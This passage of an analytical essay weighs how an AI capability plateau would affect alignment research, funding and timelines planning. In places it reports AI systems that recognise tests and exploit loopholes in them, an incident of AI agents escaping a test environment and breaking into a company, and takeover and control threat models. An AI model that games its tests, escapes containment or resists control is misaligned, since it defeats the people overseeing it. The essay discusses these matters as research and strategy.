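| Data on messy and physical work | Results on freelance projects stay flat for two years while mathematics and coding improve | A model learns an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of experience |
| Electricity and chips | Algorithms improve much more slowly as the growth of compute slows | A second company mass-produces EUV machines |
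| Investment | Revenue stays flat for a year at several leading developers | AI that does messy work brings in large numbers of new customers |
| Harder research | Progress slows even though AI runs most of the experiments | AI invents a major training method without human help |
| National rules | The United States and China both license training and keep lowering the threshold | Either one repeals its limits to catch up with a rival |
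| Agreement | The two countries let inspectors count each other's chips | An inspector finds a large secret training run, or a dangerous model becomes trainable on a few hundred chips |

Standard benchmarks are less useful as warning signs because AI can quickly reach high scores on them. The appliedAI Institute associates a plateau with scores that stay below 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, but the best score it lists is already 84.6 per cent. Such high scores make an immediate stall less likely, but they don't show whether AI can run a shop.

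Erdil's predictions for 2027 are a better test of physical ability. He expects AI to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If robots still can't do this at the end of 2027, Erdil will have been too optimistic, even though his timelines are fairly long.

The AI Futures Project's forecast offers an early test of research feedback. Suppose we begin with a one in eight chance of a plateau until 2050. If there is going to be a plateau, we give a 20 per cent chance to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, since AI might master research and still fail at other work. If there isn't, we give 75 per cent. Should 2028 end without such a researcher, the chance of a plateau rises to

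(0.125 × 0.80)/(0.125 × 0.80 + 0.875 × 0.25) = 31%.

If one arrives by then, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. A pause would make the test much less informative, since the AI might be missing only because people had stopped trying to build it.

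## What a plateau would mean for alignment work

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to find ways of checking that they do. Much of their work is preparation for AI more capable than the people supervising it. A plateau would postpone, or perhaps prevent, the danger from such AI, but today's AI can already do serious harm. The cause of the plateau would also affect which research was most useful.

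### Risks that remain below human level

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. Many of these risks don't depend on AI reaching human level. In 2025, for example, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons.

Misuse could become more common in the early years of a plateau. Free models would soon catch up with the best commercial ones, and people could then run them without safeguards. But defenders would no longer face a more capable attacker every few months.

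A plateau caused by a lack of data would do little to limit cyberattacks, because hacking is a verifiable task in which the attacker either gets into a computer or doesn't. 80,000 Hours expects AI to be superhuman at hacking within a couple of years. It describes an incident in which thousands of AI agents worked together to find unknown software flaws, escape from their test environment and break into a real company.

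Companies would also keep using unreliable agents. Better testing would help, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently when companies use it.

Small yearly risks add up over a long plateau. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe, the chance over 30 years is 14 per cent. If better defences halve the yearly risk every ten years, the total falls to about 8 per cent.

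Power could still become concentrated in the companies or governments that own the best models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that whoever controls superintelligence might take over. If AI stayed below human level, a would-be dictator would still need officials, soldiers and engineers for the work it couldn't do, and they could refuse. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, also suggests that slower progress makes a coup less likely. Taylor guesses that a United States with a decisive lead over other countries from AI would face a 22 per cent risk of a coup if AI fully automated AI research by 2027, but 7 per cent if this took until 2045.

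A plateau would reduce the risk of a takeover by AI itself more than any other risk. To seize power, an AI would have to carry out long, messy operations while people tried to stop it, and one that can't run a shop at a profit would probably fail. A plateau would also prevent an intelligence explosion, in which people might have to make a century's worth of decisions about new technology in ten years. Both dangers would return if the plateau ended.

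### If data is the limit

If AI masters verifiable tasks but not messy work, the main alignment problem is getting trustworthy judgement from it where nobody can easily check the result. Suppose an organisation gives AI 1,000 jobs a month, and 30 of the results have a serious hidden fault. If the jobs are programs and automatic tests catch 95 per cent of the faults, one or two faulty results get through, compared with 18 if the jobs are policy reports and human reviewers catch 40 per cent.

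Solving this problem might end the plateau. With a method that reliably separated good policy reports from bad ones, people would know which to trust, but developers could also use it to train a better model. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises the worry that better-aligned models will speed up the development of more powerful ones. (LLMs are large language models, and x-risk is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) The worry is especially serious here because the inability to judge policy reports limits both safety and capability.

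Safety researchers should still work on the problem. According to the post, models will probably help build their successors, so people need them to try their best on work that is hard to check and to admit when they have failed. But progress on this problem will probably shorten the plateau, so researchers should have other safeguards ready.

### If chips, electricity or ideas are scarce

A shortage of chips or electricity would mainly give alignment researchers more time. Today, a team that needs a year to understand how a model works internally finishes after newer models have replaced it. If each model stayed in use for five years, the team's findings would be useful for much longer. But safety researchers also need chips for their experiments, and in a shortage they would have to compete for them with companies that have much more money.

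Forethought expects that an intelligence explosion would be slower if it came after a long delay than if it came early. AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Software is the quickest of these to improve, so it would probably cause an early explosion. A later one would be more likely to depend on factories, which take years to build. Governments would then have more warning, and might be able to use human-level AI for safety research before superhuman AI arrived.

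If AI stalled because research had become too hard, there might be much less warning before progress resumed. Someone could discover a better training method and use it on existing chips. Safety researchers would have gained years to prepare, but they couldn't judge how many were left by counting new factories or power stations.

### If governments hold AI back

Strict rules in one country would make safety work more important wherever development continued. Forethought thinks building a community of AI safety researchers in China is more valuable if human-level AI is far off, because such a community takes a long time to build and China is more likely to be in the lead by then. An American organisation that worked only with American companies could lose most of its influence if those companies had to stop.

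Under an international agreement, the main technical problem would be detecting forbidden training as the necessary equipment got smaller. The agreement would also need institutions that could keep skilled inspectors, money and political support through decades in which nothing went wrong. Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that some international agreements may require many sequential steps. Governments might be unable to complete them quickly, even if they suddenly became willing.

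A halt could end abruptly, and the overhang might let developers make years of progress within months. Safety researchers would need tests and emergency plans ready before the halt ended. Even after decades of studying models below the limit, they would have had no chance to practise on stronger ones. An agreement could raise the limit in small steps and require new tests after each one, though a country that broke the agreement would skip the tests.

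### If the money runs out

A funding crash would shrink safety budgets as well as AI companies. In *AI stocks could crash*, Todd points out that many donors to AI safety own shares in AI companies, and that their other investments would probably fall at the same time. He also expects a crash to make safety advocates look like alarmists and new laws harder to pass for some years. Organisations that cut projects might lose morale and staff.

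Anthropic's stock market listing has since made much more money depend on one share price. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Charities for global health and animal welfare also hope for some of this money, so AI safety may get only a small part. PitchBook's estimates suggest that the shares might fall by 70 to 81 per cent if profit margins shrank, which would leave the pledge worth $21 billion to $34 billion.

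One argument for holding AI shares anyway is that donors then have more money when AI advances quickly and the danger is greatest, and less when it stalls. Todd calls this "mission hedging". It works badly if AI shares crash because of high interest rates or a recession, since the safety budget then shrinks although AI is no safer. Readers of his post also objected that donors with AI shares have a financial reason to oppose a pause.

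### The bubble argument

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an online essay from about the end of 2025, considers what a crash would mean for alignment. It defines a bubble as AI companies being unable to earn enough to justify the investment in them. The signs it lists are poor returns for businesses that had invested in AI, persistent factual errors, and slow improvement outside programming.

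The essay argues that if language models were a quick route to AGI, there would be no bubble, so if there is a bubble, they are probably not on the route at all. In that case, researchers would have more time, and useful models for alignment research. But AI companies have used talk of dangerous AGI to attract investors, so after a crash people would dismiss warnings about the danger as a sales technique. Funders, journalists and talented recruits would lose interest.

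The essay recommends several ways to prepare:

- Use the harm that AI already does, such as manipulating vulnerable people, to illustrate the alignment problem.
- Work more closely with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms.
- Work out what kept language models from becoming AGI, so as to judge the next promising method better.
- Criticise companies that misled the public.
- Plan for smaller budgets and a more hostile public.

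Readers disputed the evidence. One replied that scaling laws, the formulas relating a model's loss to its training compute, still held. The reader expected models trained with 100 to 400 times as much compute by 2029 to 2031, and thought a crash might cut that figure by at most a factor of three. The reader added that Google could survive a crash and hire researchers from failed companies. The essay's author answered that each new model had been better than the last, but all still failed on unfamiliar problems.

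Another reader pointed out that OpenAI's revenue had grown about 3.5-fold in a year and Anthropic's ninefold. The author replied that the companies were losing money on each customer. The reader then argued that a slowdown would improve their finances, because each model would earn money for longer before it became obsolete. A third person doubted this, arguing that Chinese companies could copy a leading model within six months and sell it for little more than it costs to run.

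Events in 2026 have supported the critics. AI improved rapidly in mathematics and on freelance projects. The reader who defended scaling had guessed that the leading company's revenue would reach $50 billion a year by 2030, and had called that guess very conservative. Anthropic passed that rate in the third quarter of 2026.

The essay's reasoning also has a gap, because by its own definition a bubble could burst when free models forced prices down, even if the technology was transforming the economy. A crash would then be weak evidence about whether language models can lead to AGI. Todd wrote that a 50 per cent fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to his estimate of when transformative AI would arrive, but would hardly change how much he thought people should spend on safety. If safety researchers treated a crash as proof of a plateau, they might relax just as the surviving companies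 bought cheap data centres.

The advice is still worth following. Lost money and credibility would hurt safety work whether or not AI had stopped improving.

### Whether today's methods would still work

After a long funding crash, AI might advance again by a different method, as it did when neural networks replaced expert systems. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* warns that progress on aligning language models may not carry over to systems that don't use them.

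*Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk* is more hopeful. Tests that examine only behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its user, could run unchanged on a new kind of AI. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might partly transfer. Many of its methods look for the few components active during a task, and any general AI probably needs only a small part of its knowledge at a time.

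Methods that monitor a model's written reasoning would be useless for an AI that didn't write any. Other tests could still be run but give misleading results. For example, a questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in language models might not predict how another kind of system would behave.

Forethought notes that the current method may also be unusually safe. Language models learn much about human values from human text, which makes it easier to train them to act on those values. An AI trained from scratch to win strategy games wouldn't have that advantage. If a new method ended the plateau, people could face a harder alignment problem, although they would have had longer to prepare.

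### The leverage argument

Many people in AI safety work as if human-level AI were close, even if they aren't sure it is. Their main reason is leverage, meaning how much good a given amount of work does if human-level AI arrives at a particular time. If AI is equally likely to reach human level soon or to plateau, and an hour of work does four times as much good in the first case, then that case accounts for 80 per cent of the work's expected benefit.

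A reader commenting on Ord (2026), *Broad Timelines*, argued in detail for safety work that assumes AI will come soon. If it does, fewer people will have worked on its safety, so each person's work will matter more. The world will have changed less, which makes it easier to choose a useful project. The danger is also greater, so there is more of it to reduce. The commenter put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years at 50 per cent, and thought that work for this case would usually help in the slower ones too.

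Delaney adds that someone who prepares for AI in 2028 can make new plans if it doesn't come, but someone who prepares for 2045 may have no time to adjust if it arrives early. He thinks the arguments for acting on short timelines are slightly stronger overall, and suggests planning for a date with only a 30 per cent chance of AI arriving before it.

### Why slow work can be worth starting now

Some of the most valuable projects grow slowly. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Over the 18 years from 2027 to 2045, that rate would multiply its resources 5.6 to 55 times. Early work in a new field can also grow in this way. Ord recalls that ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments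 want their advice.

The chance that AI arrives first is often a weaker objection to slow projects than it seems. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a one in five chance of transformative AI before then, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the expected value it would otherwise have. A project with twice the benefit of a faster alternative would still be better after that reduction, unless the faster one gained enough from leverage to make up the difference.

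Taylor and MacAskill also estimate how good the future would be if AI didn't take over. They put its value 30 to 50 per cent higher if AI fully automated AI research by 2035 than if it did so by 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. Someone working on the 2027 case would therefore have to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 30 to 50 per cent more to do as much good as someone working on the 2035 case. Taylor and MacAskill admit that they might have reached a different result on another day.

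They conclude that experienced researchers should concentrate on early dates, while funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should tentatively plan for dates like 2045. A plateau would strengthen the case for this long-term work, provided the organisations doing it survived and kept their original aims.

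Safety advocates risk their credibility when they predict a specific year. Ord expects them to lose credibility in 2027, because many news reports treated the AI 2027 scenario as a firm prediction. The damage would be worst during a plateau, when advocates would still need people to listen to their warnings about misuse and about what might happen when progress resumed. They can reduce this risk by giving a range of dates and by basing requests for new laws on harm that AI can already do.

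### Dividing effort between the two cases

Suppose a funder can choose between two projects. Project A prepares emergency safeguards for the next generation of models. It is worth 2 units if AI comes soon and nothing at a plateau. Project B trains new safety researchers, and is worth 0.5 if AI comes soon and 4 at a plateau. If *p* is the chance that AI comes soon, their expected values are

A = 2*p* and B = 0.5*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3.5*p*.

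They are equal when 5.5*p* = 4, so B is better unless *p* is more than about 73 per cent.

A funder with a large budget shouldn't put everything into the better project if the first dollars do the most good. Suppose that each project's value is proportional to the square root of its share of the budget, so that four times the money only doubles the benefit. The best share for A is then A²/(A² + B²), where A and B are the expected values above:

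| Chance that AI comes soon | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Best share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 3.13 | 2% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.25 | 16% |
| 73% | 1.45 | 1.45 | 50% |
| 87.5% | 1.75 | 0.94 | 78% |

Even in the last row, where the chance of a plateau is one in eight, B should get more than a fifth of the money.

Delaney's point about changing plans favours A. Suppose the funder could pay for A now and switch to B after five years if AI hadn't come. If B's benefits grow by 15 per cent a year, starting five years late halves B's value if AI plateaus, from 4 to 2. Doing A first is then worth about 2 whatever happens, and beats starting with B when *p* is above about 57 per cent.

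These examples leave out the possibility that transformative AI arrives in, say, 2038, Ord's median date. Project A would probably be out of date by then, while the researchers from project B would be in mid-career. Including such dates would make B more attractive.

### Work that helps in both cases

A project that is useful whether or not AI comes soon can be the best choice even if it is never the best in hindsight. If the funder could choose only one, a project worth 1.8 units in either case would beat both A and B whenever *p* was between 63 and 90 per cent.

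Several kinds of safety work are like this:

| Work | Use if AI comes soon | Use at a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities and deception | Decide whether to release the next model | Find faults in models that people use for decades |
| Limits on what an untrusted AI can do | Contain a model that might resist control | Contain unreliable agents |
| Ways to judge work that is hard to check | Check safety research done by AI | Make AI's advice on messy work more trustworthy |
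| Stronger computer security | Keep thieves from stealing powerful models | Protect hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted hackers |
| Ways to verify limits on training | Make a quick pause possible | Maintain an agreement for decades |
| Legal limits on the use of AI to seize power | Prevent a sudden coup | Prevent a gradual loss of freedom |

A plateau would allow more time for theoretical alignment research, which can take decades, but this research could also be useful without a plateau. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research programme is useful if AI comes soon, because people could ask AIs to continue it. Without such a programme, people would have to rely more on AI's own judgement about which research to do. A written list of unsolved problems and failed approaches would help whoever took over the work, whether an AI in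 2028 or a graduate student in 2045.
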